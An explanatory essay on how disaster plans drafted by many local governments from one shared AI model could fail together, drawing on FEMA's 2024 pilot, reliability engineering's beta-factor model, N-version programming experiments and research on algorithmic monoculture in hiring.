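# Correlated failure when many institutions draft plans from one AI model

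## Local disaster plans and how AI came to draft them

Local governments, hospitals and companies write disaster plans, and some now draft them with generative AI. Only a few companies make the leading models, so many institutions can use the same model or closely related ones. Their plans may then rest on the same assumptions and leave out the same things, so one event could defeat many plans at once. This is the risk of correlated failure, in which failures occur together more often than they would if they were independent.

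Suppose that fifty counties along one river system each ask the same model for a flood plan, and that most of the drafts rely on neighbouring counties to lend pumps and boats. Each planner types in the county's name, its population and a few past floods, and the model supplies the rest. Relying on neighbours is sensible when one county floods, but if the whole river rises, these counties will all be waiting for each other's equipment. A consultant who wrote all fifty plans could have made the same mistake, and planners copied each other's documents long before they had chatbots. AI drafting should therefore be compared with how counties drafted plans before AI, rather than with fifty planners working independently, which probably never happened.

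### What the plans are and who writes them

A hazard mitigation plan covers the years before a disaster. The local government identifies the natural hazards that could strike its area, assesses what they would damage, and chooses actions to reduce long-term losses, such as raising houses above flood level, widening culverts, or buying out properties that flood repeatedly. Under the federal rule, *Local Mitigation Plans* (2010) in the Code of Federal Regulations, the plan represents the community's commitment to reduce its risks and guides officials in committing resources to that work.

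An emergency operations plan sets out who does what during a disaster, including who can order an evacuation, which department opens the shelters, who keeps in touch with the hospitals and who asks the state for help. Planners usually write a basic plan and attach annexes for particular tasks and hazards. A county that asks a chatbot for "a flood plan" could mean either an operations plan or a mitigation plan. If a mitigation plan omits a hazard, the community never builds the projects that would have protected it, and nobody may notice for decades, whereas a wrong assumption in an operations plan can do harm within hours. The main federal experiment with AI drafting concerned mitigation plans, so much less is known about using AI to draft operations plans.

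Often very few people write these documents. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, notes that many smaller emergency management offices have one full-time employee or none, and rely on part-timers, volunteers and officials who hold a second job in the same government. Other communities hire a consultant. Some avoid the work by joining a larger plan. In Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, for example, municipalities can take part in the county's plan, adopt it, and so qualify for mitigation grants without creating their own, according to the county's *Municipal Participation* page. Even without AI, one document can therefore already serve as the plan for dozens of local governments.

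Tiny offices take on these long technical documents to qualify for federal grants. The Disaster Mitigation Act of 2000 made planning a condition of several kinds of federal aid. A local government must have a plan approved by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) before it can receive project money from the Hazard Mitigation Grant Program, which pays for risk reduction after disasters. In a regulatory filing, FEMA lists the other programmes with a planning requirement, including Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC), a revolving loan fund, flood mitigation grants, and grants to repair dangerous dams. For the flood grants, the Code of Federal Regulations also requires the plan to address the flood hazards the community has identified and provide for reducing losses to insurable buildings.

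In extraordinary circumstances, FEMA can make an exception and release money from the Hazard Mitigation Grant Program to a community without a plan, but it must then approve one within 12 months of the award. If a plan's approval lapses, FEMA may withhold further funds until the plan is approved again. A small county could lose access to large sums. BRIC and the Hazard Mitigation Grant Program together allocated over $3 billion in fiscal year 2023, according to FEMA's *Planning Assistant for Resilient Communities (PARC) Pilot Project* fact sheet. Future funding is less certain because, as Jensen and colleagues observe, federal policy now shifts more of the cost of disasters to states and localities.

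A local planner therefore needs to write a good plan, but also to get one approved soon by reviewers who check it against FEMA's published guide. These aims can conflict. A tool that writes competent official prose in minutes is very useful for getting approval, whether or not it makes the plan better.

### How a language model drafts text

A large language model is a program with billions of numerical settings, called weights, which its developer adjusts during training until the program is good at predicting how a text continues. The developer then trains it further towards answers that people rate highly, which tends to concentrate it on a few favoured ways of answering. To draft a plan, the model starts from the planner's request and calculates a probability for each word or fragment of a word that could come next. The software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the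 text and repeats the process, many thousands of times for a long document. Every user of the same model version draws on the same weights, so two planners who type identical requests get identical probabilities, and their drafts differ only because the picking is random. If their requests differ, the drafts will differ on those points but be similar on anything neither request covers. Anything a planner leaves unspecified is a delegated choice, which the model makes. Suppose the model gives an 80% probability to a three-day power cut, and none of fifty planners mentions power. About forty of the plans will then assume three days. Planners guessing without the model might also favour three days, but they would draw on fifty different sets of experience.

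Detailed requests help make plans from the same model less alike. A planner who describes the county's substations, its one bridge and the nursing home behind the levee leaves the model fewer choices to make. Unfortunately, the planners with the least time to write such a request have the strongest reason to use the tool.

### FEMA's pilot

The US government tried using AI to draft mitigation plans in 2024. That March, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), FEMA's parent department, published an AI roadmap with three pilot projects. One was a FEMA tool that would help local governments understand how to write a plan and would draft parts of it from public sources. Security Today's *DHS Unveils Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2024) reported the department's reasoning that mitigation plans are a foundation for resilience but take a long time to produce, and that communities short of resources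 struggle with them. FEDagent's *DHS Announces AI Roadmap, Pilot Projects* put the cost of the three pilots at about $5 million and reported that each team would work with experts in privacy, cybersecurity and civil rights.

FEMA called its project the Planning Assistant for Resilient Communities. It ran in two of the agency's ten regions, Region II (New York, New Jersey, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands) and Region VI (Texas and four neighbouring states). FEMA chose them because their communities varied and were at different stages of planning. Participants used the assistant and other approved AI tools, took online training, and received job aids on writing prompts. FEMA promised regular audits and human checks on the output. Communities were meant to use the time saved on drafting for public meetings and the mitigation strategy, the part of the plan where a community decides what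 to do.

The stated aim was for communities to combine the tool with their own demographic and environmental data so that each plan fitted local needs. If that worked, it would address the worry about fifty identical flood plans, because local data leaves fewer choices to the model. But the fact sheet also mentions a supporting collection of publicly accessible FEMA documents and existing mitigation plans, which every participating community could draw on. A gap common to the older plans could therefore pass into the new ones even if each county entered its own data carefully.

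The results came out in October 2024 and were thin, though DHS declared all three pilots successfully tested. According to Washington Technology's *DHS highlights hiring and project milestones on anniversary of Biden’s AI order* (2024), the department described FEMA's pilot as a language model that generated draft plans customised to communities' needs. It reported one lesson, that helping users understand AI and hearing directly from users in the communities is "an important first step" before building generative AI into an existing process. The other two pilots produced more results. Immigration officers gave good reviews to a tool that trained them for interviews, and criminal investigators found that open-source models gave them room to experiment. FedScoop's *DHS touts AI work and pilots a year after executive order* concluded that FEMA appeared to be at a preliminary phase with the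 technology, which seems fair.

The reported results don't include how many communities took part, how many drafts they produced, or whether FEMA approved any plan that began as one of those drafts. Unfortunately, DHS also did not report any comparison of drafts from different communities. The pilot was close to an ideal setting for finding out whether the drafts resembled each other more than ordinary plans do, because many communities in two regions used the same set of tools.

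DHS turned the lessons of the three pilots into a playbook for other public bodies in January 2025, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. Government Technology's *DHS Releases Playbook for Public-Sector AI Deployment* lists its seven steps:

1. Develop uses that serve the organisation's mission.
2. Build coalitions and sound governance.
3. Make use of existing tools and infrastructure.
4. Use AI responsibly and safely.
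5. Measure progress.
6. Train staff and hire technical talent.
7. Seek feedback from users.

Nextgov's *DHS launches new AI playbook for public sector* (2025) gives much the same list and stresses support from senior leaders. According to a more detailed summary by the law firm Alston & Bird, organisations should start with narrow pilots, define success in advance, and test the tool repeatedly with the people who will use it. They should not base critical decisions solely on AI output, and should add human review where necessary. Each organisation should also weigh commercial, open-source and open-weight models against its own needs.

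The playbook's guidance is sensible for one agency buying one tool. A single organisation could find all the risks that Alston & Bird mention from it (inaccuracy, discrimination, loss of privacy, biased data) by examining its own output. But a county that followed every step could check its draft line by line, find it reasonable, and have no way of telling that forty other counties had adopted the same line. Human review would still help where the shared line was plainly wrong for the county.

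### How far the practice has spread

The RAND study, published in August 2026, gives the fullest picture of the AI products emergency managers can buy. Between October 2025 and March 2026, Jensen and colleagues searched for relevant products using language models, company databases, web searches, lists of conference exhibitors and recommendations. They found 1,892 candidates and kept 1,179 products from 717 companies. Of these, 53% support disaster response, 36% support recovery, and only 12% support preparedness, which includes planning. More than 40% of all the products are general-purpose tools that weren't designed specifically for emergencies.

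Emergency management offices' use of AI lags well behind the supply of tools. Jensen and colleagues judge that most state, local, tribal and territorial offices are still in the earliest stages of adoption, and that the adopters are mostly the larger and richer ones. They rely on a 2025 survey by Argonne National Laboratory, in which 11% of local offices had an AI resource in-house and 37% had none and could not get one. Offices serving more than 500,000 people were over twice as likely to have access as those serving fewer than 50,000. Only 3% of state offices provide AI resources to local or tribal ones. The survey data were more than a year old when RAND used them, and Jensen and colleagues allow that access may have grown since. They also think adoption is further along, though uneven, among utilities, nonprofits and public health agencies, mostly for administrative work and communication.

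Practitioners' attitudes fit this slow start. A Virginia Tech case study, *To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), drew on workshops with American emergency managers and found most of them cautious. Tools like ChatGPT had made training more efficient and engaging, but had also raised concerns about accuracy and overreliance.

*AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* (Makridis) reports Gallup polling from the last quarter of 2025, in which 43% of US public-sector employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 21% used it several times a week or daily. The share using it at least a few times a year had been 17% in the second quarter of 2023 and 28% a year later. Among private-sector employees it was 41% in the 2025 poll, so government was no longer behind on this measure, although private-sector workers were more likely to be frequent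 users. By the second quarter of 2026, 52% of all US workers used AI in their jobs, according to Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, so the public-sector share has probably risen since.

The Gallup figures cover teachers, clerks and analysts as well as the few people who write disaster plans, so 43% is not an estimate of the share of planners who use AI. But the figures suggest why the count of offices with "access" could mislead. Makridis points out that generative AI tools are cheap and need little training, so employees can try them without any formal programme. Only 37% of public-sector employees said their organisation had a clear AI strategy. An official in a county with no AI budget may still paste last cycle's flood chapter into a free chatbot and ask for an update. A market survey or a question about office resources could miss that.

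The number of disaster plans that AI has helped draft is unknown. Jensen and colleagues state that they did not directly observe which products particular jurisdictions use or how well those products perform. Gallup asked about AI use in general, and DHS reported a pilot without giving its size.

It is also unknown which models were used to draft the plans, and for correlated failure this may be the more important gap. Different products can run on the same model, so the list of 1,179 products doesn't show how many models are in use. Jensen and colleagues found, among other privacy concerns, that some products pass users' prompts and documents to outside providers of language models. Two counties that buy from different vendors may therefore be drafting with the same model without knowing it. Conversely, two officials who both say they "used ChatGPT" a year apart may have used quite different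 versions. Measuring how many plans share a model would require the model's name and version for each draft, and neither FEMA's pilot results nor the RAND survey provides them.

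## What correlated failure is and when it matters

The more often many counties' plans would fail together, the more it matters that the counties drafted them with one model. Two plans fail independently if the failure of one doesn't change the probability that the other fails. If each plan fails one time in ten and the failures are independent, both fail one time in a hundred. The failures are correlated if both plans fail more often than that. In the extreme case, where neither plan ever fails without the other, both fail one time in ten.

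Correlation changes how widely the number of failures varies, but not the average, which is the sum of the separate probabilities. Fifty plans that each fail one time in ten produce five failures on average, however closely the plans are linked. If the plans are independent, between two and eight fail about nine times in ten. If they are all copies of one plan, none fail nine times in ten, and all fifty fail the rest of the time. Statisticians say that correlation fattens the tail, or extreme end, of the range, meaning that extreme outcomes become more likely.

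### An illustrative example

In the earlier example of fifty counties along one river, suppose a flood along its whole length tests all fifty plans at once. The counties can rescue each other if at most ten plans fail, but if more fail, too few counties will have pumps, boats and crews to spare. These figures are illustrative and do not estimate how often real plans fail.

Suppose first that the counties write their plans independently and each plan fails with probability 10%. On average, five fail. The chance that exactly *k* plans fail is C(50, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(50−*k*), where C(50, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* counties out of fifty. Summing this from *k* = 11 to 50 gives a chance of about 0.9% that eleven or more plans fail, so the counties are overwhelmed in roughly one such flood in a hundred.

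Now suppose all fifty counties adopt the same draft from a shared model, and the draft is better than the average planner's, with only a 4% chance of failing. On average, two plans fail instead of five. But there is a 4% chance that all fifty fail, so the counties are now about four times as likely to be overwhelmed.

Which situation is better depends on how the harm adds up. If the counties couldn't help each other, and each failed plan did the same damage regardless of the rest, only the average number of failures would matter, and the shared draft would be better. Correlation is harmful when a group can absorb a few failures but not many, as with counties that rely on mutual aid. It can help when one failure is enough to harm everyone. If the fifty counties each maintained a stretch of one levee, and a single failure flooded them all, they would flood 99.5% of the time with independent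 plans and only 4% of the time with the shared draft.

The shared draft's weakness would also be hard to see. If each flood were a separate test of the draft, the counties would have no failed plans in 24 floods out of 25, whereas counties with independent plans would have at least one in nearly every flood. The chance that ten floods in a row would reveal nothing wrong with the shared draft is 66%, and officials looking at that record would reasonably conclude that it worked.

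### How much sharing is too much

Fifty real drafts from one model would not be identical, so we need to ask how much of their failure would be shared. Reliability engineers describe shared failure with a simple tool called the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975 and which spread from the nuclear industry to many others. Engineers often install two or three sensors where one would do, in case one breaks. The duplicates don't help if something breaks all of them, such as a technician who miscalibrates every sensor in the same way. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, explains that the model splits a component's failure rate λ into an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a common part, βλ. β is therefore the fraction of failures that have a common cause, which is also the probability that a given component's failure had one.

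For the counties, each plan fails with probability 4%, and a fraction β of that probability comes from a common cause, such as a mistake that the shared model put into every draft. All fifty plans then fail together with probability 0.04β. The other failures are independent, and the chance that they alone cause more than ten plans to fail is at most a few in a million, small enough to ignore. If 0.04β = 0.0094, which means β ≈ 0.23, the shared model is as likely to overwhelm the counties as the independent planners were.

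Using the model gives the counties fewer failures on average, but it lowers their chance of being overwhelmed only if less than about a quarter of the failures have a common cause. Above that share, it raises the chance. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the model more than halves the failure rate. If drafts from the model failed 10% of the time, like the planners' own, any common cause would raise the chance of being overwhelmed, and a β of a quarter would raise it from 0.9% to about 2.6%.

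A quarter is high by engineering standards. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, gives β values of 0.5% to 5% for the logic units that process signals and 1% to 10% for sensors and valves. A checklist that Humphreys proposed in 1987 can give values up to 30%, but only if the equipment gets the worst mark on every item. Both checklists are for equipment whose designers can separate the duplicates and test them together. Disaster plans have no comparable checklist. Humphreys' items include similarity of design, physical separation, procedures and training, and fifty drafts from one model would presumably score badly on similarity.

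As Rausand and Lundteigen point out, the model assumes that a common cause brings down every component. This is an important simplification, because a mistake about evacuating nursing homes would affect only counties that have them. But a common cause can be serious without reaching every county. In the example, a mistake that defeats eleven plans does as much damage to mutual aid as one that defeats all fifty.

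Engineers also separate the root cause of a common failure from the coupling factor, the property that exposes several components to it. If all fifty plans count on the neighbours' pumps, the bad assumption is the root cause and the shared model is the coupling factor. Counties can reduce the risk by correcting the assumption, or by drafting in different ways so that fewer of them make it. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) applies this reasoning to software in digital control systems, where redundant components can fail together because of how they are coupled.

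### What happened when programmers worked separately

In the 1970s and 1980s, some software engineers proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system runs every version and uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, a few mediocre programs make one very reliable system. Designers were already using forms of the idea in safety-critical equipment, including the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310.

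Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed mathematically why separately written programs probably don't fail independently. They considered all the programmers who might write a given program, and measured the difficulty of each input *x* by θ(*x*), the proportion whose programs would fail on it. Two programs chosen at random both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is the mean of θ², whereas independence requires it to equal the square of the mean of θ. The difference is the variance of θ, which is positive unless every input is equally hard. So when some inputs are harder than others, programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the programmers never meet.

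Suppose that 1% of inputs are tricky, and that half of all programs fail on each tricky input while none fail on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.5% of inputs on average, which looks reliable. If failures were independent, two programs chosen at random would both fail on 0.0025% of inputs. They actually both fail on 0.25%, a hundred times as often.

The same reasoning applies to plans, with disasters in place of inputs. Some disasters are harder to plan for than others, so even fifty planners who had never seen each other's work would tend to write plans that fail in the same ones.

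In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for every program so that the tests wouldn't filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared each one's 241 outputs per case with those of a trusted reference program.

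Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, while their individual failure rates imply only about 126 such cases if failures were independent. Three or more failed together on 704 cases, where fewer than one would be expected under independence, and eight failed together on two cases.

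About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found appeared in more than one program. For example, each program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which it can do by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180. The students made this natural mistake independently, and no ambiguity in the specification caused it. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, had several faults in common with others.

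Knight and Leveson suggested two explanations. The first, from Eckhardt and Lee, is that some parts of a problem are harder than others. The second is that testing removes unusual mistakes but leaves common ones, because testers misunderstand the same things as programmers. The second explanation is especially worrying for disaster plans, because a reviewer whose training and reference documents match the planner's may also notice unusual mistakes more easily than common ones.

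Knight and Leveson tested a single small problem and warned that the result might not extend to others. Their experiment also shows only that redundancy is less useful than the theory promised, not that it is useless. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the work strongly enough that the pair published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment by having AI agents write the same program. The 48 versions produced 429 coincident failures against an expected 115, but majority voting among three versions still cut the average number of failures by about two-thirds.

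Littlewood and Miller extended Eckhardt and Lee's model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* and showed that software versions are less likely to fail simultaneously when they are developed by different methods. With AI, the gain seems to be partial. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found that programs from different models still failed on the same tests far more often than expected by chance.

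### Three ways for plans to fail together

A common cause can take quite different forms in disaster plans, and the remedies differ too.

In one kind of correlated failure, every plan leaves out the same thing or gets it wrong, as the oil companies' spill plans for the Gulf of Mexico did in 2010. Plans drafted from one model could plausibly all neglect transport for people without cars. When New Orleans evacuated before Hurricane Katrina in 2005, many of those who had no vehicle and couldn't leave were among the more than 1,300 people who died. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Transportation-Disadvantaged Populations* (2006) that this raised questions about how well state and local planners provide for such people. A model that had learned from plans with this gap could reproduce it in new ones. Better drafting can fix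 an omission, and so can a reviewer who knows what to look for.

Plans can fail together when they rely on the same scarce resource. Each plan is reasonable by itself, but together they require more than exists. GAO's *Disaster Preparedness* (2006) describes a clear case, based on interviews with administrators from eight hospitals and six nursing homes or assisted living facilities in Mississippi after Hurricane Katrina and in Florida after Hurricane Charley (2004). Many of the administrators had signed contracts with transport companies, as planners should, but in several communities the companies had also signed contracts with other facilities nearby. GAO judged that this arrangement might be "sufficient for small evacuations", but it did not work when several facilities in the same area had to evacuate at once.

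Double-booking was not the only problem. One bus company required 24 hours' notice, the hurricanes damaged some vehicles, and one nursing home needed vehicles with power lifts for its residents' electric wheelchairs. Still, a reviewer who read any one of these plans would have found a signed contract and probably approved it. Drafting the plans differently would not have helped much, because fourteen administrators could still have called the only bus company in town. To find the double-booking, someone has to compare the plans and add up the buses. A shared model could make it worse by recommending the same kind of arrangement to facilities that would otherwise have chosen different ones.

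**Simultaneous loss of the tool.** Planners may rely on a model during a disaster as well as before it, to rewrite an evacuation route or draft a revised shelter plan overnight. If the service goes down, or the storm cuts off their internet access, they all lose this help at once, even if every written plan is sound. The hurricanes that GAO studied left landlines dead and mobile reception sporadic. Satellite phones also failed at some Mississippi hospitals, and one Florida nursing home sent an employee by car to talk to the county's emergency operations centre. Planners in these conditions could not have relied on an online chatbot. A fairly cheap remedy is to keep paper copies and staff who can revise the plan without the tool.

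### The argument in seven premises

The worry about AI drafting is mostly about omissions and mistakes, and it depends on seven claims:

1. Many institutions draft with one model, or with closely related ones.
2. Their planners leave important choices to it.
3. The model fills in those choices in much the same way for everyone.
4. Some of the common answers are wrong or incomplete.
5. Reviewers and exercises don't catch the mistakes.
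6. One event strikes many of the institutions at once.
7. Without the model, their mistakes would have been less alike.

If any of these claims is false, the worry mostly disappears. For example, a good exercise could reveal a shared mistake before a flood happens. But most of the claims can be partly true, and then the size of the risk depends on how true they are. In the beta-factor model, β depends on how true the claims about delegated choices, common answers, wrong answers and weak review are, and it matters only if the claim about a common event holds.

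The last claim determines what β should be compared with, which can change the conclusion. The illustrative example assumed that planners working without AI failed independently, which favors them. Suppose instead that their plans failed 10% of the time but 40% of those failures had a common cause, because the counties had copied the same older documents. The chance of more than ten failures would then have been 4% before anyone used AI, the same as for the wholly shared draft, which has fewer failures on average. Counties with such a history would be no worse off switching to the shared model, and any variety among its drafts would make them safer than before.

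The other two forms of correlated failure require less. Planners can double-book buses whenever an event affects a wide area and each plan is reviewed in isolation, as the Florida and Mississippi administrators did without AI. An outage can leave many planners without the tool at once if they all depend on one service.

### When one event strikes many places

A shared mistake does the most damage when one event exposes it in many places at once. In the example, if the flood hits ten counties or fewer, the other forty or more can always rescue them, because at most ten plans can fail. The shared draft is then the better plan, because its failure rate is 4% rather than 10%. Its extra risk appears only when the flood hits at least eleven counties. Whether counties should share a draft therefore depends partly on how much of the harm comes from frequent local disasters and how much from rare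 widespread ones.

A flood on a single creek is the mildest case. One county's plan fails, its neighbours send boats, and the failure may be useful because other counties with the same draft can correct their plans before they flood. But local floods can't reveal some mistakes. A plan that relies on neighbours' pumps works in every local flood, so each one would seem to confirm that the pumps will be available.

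A hurricane damages one region, so help is available from the rest of the country if someone has arranged for it. In preliminary findings from February 2006, GAO reported that hospitals and nursing homes were likely to have arranged transport and receiving facilities locally, but less likely to have done so in other localities or states. When local officials in Mississippi ran short of ambulances after Katrina, they called on a national company they had under contract, and it sent vehicles from Texas and Alabama. Hurricanes also usually give some warning. One hospital told GAO that it ordered bulk supplies 72 hours ahead, and in that time a planner could also notice that a contracted bus company had promised the same buses to other facilities.

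A grid failure can cover several states and usually comes with little warning. Engineers class the grid's collapse separately from common cause failure. Zio (2025), in lecture slides on dependent failures, uses the northeast blackout of 2003 as an example of a cascading failure, in which components share a load and the loss of one puts more strain on the others. Plans can fail in both ways during the same blackout. If fifty hospitals had all accepted a model's assumption of a three-day power cut and stored fuel to match, their generators would all stop at about the same time, which is a common cause failure. The hospitals would then all call the same fuel suppliers, and those that ran out first would send patients to the rest, which would use up their reserves faster in a cascade. The hospitals GAO visited had chosen different margins without any model. One stored enough fuel for a week and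 another was expanding its backup power to ten days, so they would not all have lost power at the same time.

A pandemic reaches nearly everywhere within weeks or months, which leaves few unaffected neighbours to lend staff or equipment. In the spring of 2020, American states and hospitals bid against each other for the same masks and ventilators, as the nursing homes had competed for buses, but across the whole country. But a pandemic also lasts long enough for planners to revise their plans during it. Places struck early can warn the others that an assumption was wrong, as with the creek floods, and a correction to a shared draft could reach every county in a day if somebody recognised that the mistake was shared.

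## The theory of algorithmic monoculture and the objections to it

Researchers who study hiring have found that sharing an algorithm can make results worse even without a disaster that strikes many places at once. They call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or model, and polyculture when decision-makers use different algorithms or their own judgment. The term monoculture comes from farming, where a region that plants a single crop can lose its whole harvest to one disease.

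The farming analogy suggests a trade-off in which a good shared algorithm improves decisions in normal times but fails everywhere when a shock arrives. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that decisions can get worse with such an algorithm even in normal times.

### Two firms and one better ranking

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither can observe it. A firm can have its own staff rank the candidates, independently of the other firm, or buy a ranking from a vendor that sells the same list to everyone. The vendor's ranking is more accurate on average. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person on its list who is still available.

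Suppose the true order is A, B, C, and the vendor's list is A, C, B, which swaps the last two candidates. If both firms buy the list, they hire A and C. If one firm instead uses its own staff's list, B, A, C, the firms hire A and B, whichever goes first. The staff's list also has one mistake, but a different one, so the firms get the best two people.

This example was chosen to work, so it's worth calculating what happens on average. Let A be worth 10, B worth 5 and C worth nothing. The Mallows model is a standard way to generate imperfect rankings, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. If the factor is 2 for the firms' staff and 2.2 for the vendor, the staff put A first 57% of the time and the vendor does so 60% of the time. The average value of a firm's hire is then:

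| | Other firm uses its staff | Other firm uses the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm uses its staff** | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| **This firm uses the vendor** | 6.41 | 6.19 |

Each firm gets a better hire by using the vendor, whatever the other firm does. So both use it, and each ends up with 6.19 instead of the 6.21 it would have had if both had relied on their staff. The loss is tiny, and it occurs only if the vendor's factor is between about 2.14 and 2.22. If the vendor were less accurate, the firms would not both use it, and if it were more accurate, they would be better off using it than relying on their staff.

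Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that such a range exists under very general conditions. However accurate the staff are, there is some more accurate vendor that each firm should use regardless of what the other does. Yet the hires would be better on average if both firms used their staff. The result resembles Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can slow down every driver.

The proof needs two conditions. One is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top person on either list is better on average than the second person on that list. The firm hiring second would therefore rather use a new, independent ranking than the one its competitor used. The other condition is that this firm does better when its competitor's ranking is less accurate, because the competitor is then less likely to have taken the best person.

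A firm whose competitor uses the vendor prefers its own staff if the vendor is no more accurate than they are, and prefers the vendor if it is nearly perfect. At some accuracy in between, the firm is indifferent, so it does as well when both firms use the vendor as when it alone relies on staff. It would do better still if its competitor also relied on staff, because it would face weaker competition. Both firms would therefore gain by giving up the vendor together. If the vendor is very slightly more accurate than at the point of indifference, each firm has a definite reason to use it, yet the hires are still worse than if neither firm did.

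The loss comes from ordinary mistakes and doesn't require a shock. The vendor's list is as accurate as promised every time, but the second firm to hire learns nothing from it that the first firm did not already use. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee that has to fill two jobs. It could rank the candidates once and hire the top two, or it could hire the top person, meet again the next day and rank the rest again. Under Kleinberg and Raghavan's conditions, meeting again is better. They also point out that the harm could be hard to notice because it causes no dramatic failure.

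The size of the effect varies. In one example, with three candidates and normally distributed errors, the firms' hires are about 4% worse when both use the algorithm. In an example with three firms, each firm's utility is about 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. Some kinds of error produce no loss. Under the Plackett-Luce model, another standard model of ranking, an independent list is no more useful to the second firm than an equally accurate shared one, so each firm should use the best ranking available.

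The loss can be larger if the shared source is no more accurate than the alternatives. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two firms use AI agents to screen applicants, half of whom are highly productive. Each agent can read either CVs or reference letters, which are equally informative. If one agent reads CVs and the other reads letters, 73% of the people hired are highly productive, compared with 69% if both read the same documents.

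### Many firms and different kinds of error

With many firms, polyculture can do far better than monoculture. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, modelled a market with many firms and more applicants than jobs. Firms estimate each applicant's value with some random error, and each firm makes offers to everyone whose estimate is above its cutoff. Applicants take the offer they like best. Under monoculture, all the firms share a single estimate of each applicant, while under polyculture each firm makes its own, so an applicant gets a job if at least one firm's estimate is above its cutoff.

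Under polyculture, an applicant's chances therefore depend on their highest estimate, which can be surprisingly informative. Suppose that Alice is a better applicant than Bob but that a single estimate puts Bob ahead 25% of the time. If the errors are spread evenly over a fixed range and ten firms each make an estimate, Bob's highest estimate beats Alice's about 3% of the time at most. As the number of firms grows, they hire almost exactly the best applicants, even though each firm's estimates are noisy. Under monoculture, adding firms doesn't help, because they all use the same estimate. So with enough firms, polyculture leads to better hires even if the shared algorithm is much more accurate than any one firm.

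This result holds if very large errors are rare enough, as with a bell curve. Peng and Garg (2024), in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, proved that the opposite happens if large errors are fairly common, as under a Pareto distribution, which economists often use to describe wealth. In a large market, some college or firm then greatly overestimates almost every applicant, so places go to applicants at random. In their simulations, adding colleges made little difference when errors followed an exponential distribution, which falls between these two cases.

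Monoculture is also better for many applicants. In the 2023 model, everyone hired under monoculture gets their favourite firm, because an applicant who impresses one firm impresses them all. Since the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without work with or without monoculture.

### The case that monoculture is less harmful

Raghavan later reconsidered the subject with the philosopher Brian Hedden, and their paper *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan 2026) concludes that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. They reject the best-known objection, that anyone the shared algorithm rejects once will be rejected everywhere. They argue that if one firm hires the top candidate, the next firm moves on to the runner-up, and the number of jobs stays the same. They take the argument about lost information more seriously, but give three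 reasons why it is weaker than it seems.

Their first reason is that Kleinberg and Raghavan, like Peng and Garg, assumed that decision-makers without a shared algorithm make independent errors, but people's errors are correlated. Hiring managers, for example, tend to overestimate attractive candidates and underestimate those with foreign accents. Separate algorithms also make similar errors, partly because developers train them on overlapping data. The more the errors overlap, the smaller the benefit of polyculture.

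Hedden and Raghavan also argue that the loss is limited when firms can choose whether to share a ranking. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Robert Kleinberg (not Jon Kleinberg, who wrote the 2021 paper), Sinanaj and Tardos proved a bound on this loss for any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private rankings. If no firm could gain if it alone switched rankings, the total value of the people hired is at least half of the best that the available rankings allow.

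The argument compares the actual hires with those under the best arrangement. In the first case, at least half of the value under the best arrangement comes from people whom other firms have already hired by the time a given firm chooses. Those people are among the actual hires, so the actual total is at least half of the best. Otherwise, more than half of the value comes from people who are still available, and firms could get at least that much by switching to the rankings they use under the best arrangement. Since no firm wants to switch, their actual hires must already be worth at least that much.

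The bound requires that no candidate has negative value and that, for any two candidates, a ranking is at least as likely to put the better one ahead of the worse one as behind it. If a ranking can be biased so that the wrong order is up to twice as likely as the right one, the guarantee falls from one half of the best total to one fifth. With no limit on bias, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

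Their third reason is that a single algorithm, called an ensemble, can combine the estimates of several others, for example by averaging them. An ensemble that everyone uses is a monoculture, but it has all the information that was spread across the polyculture. At worst, it could simulate the polyculture and produce the same hires.

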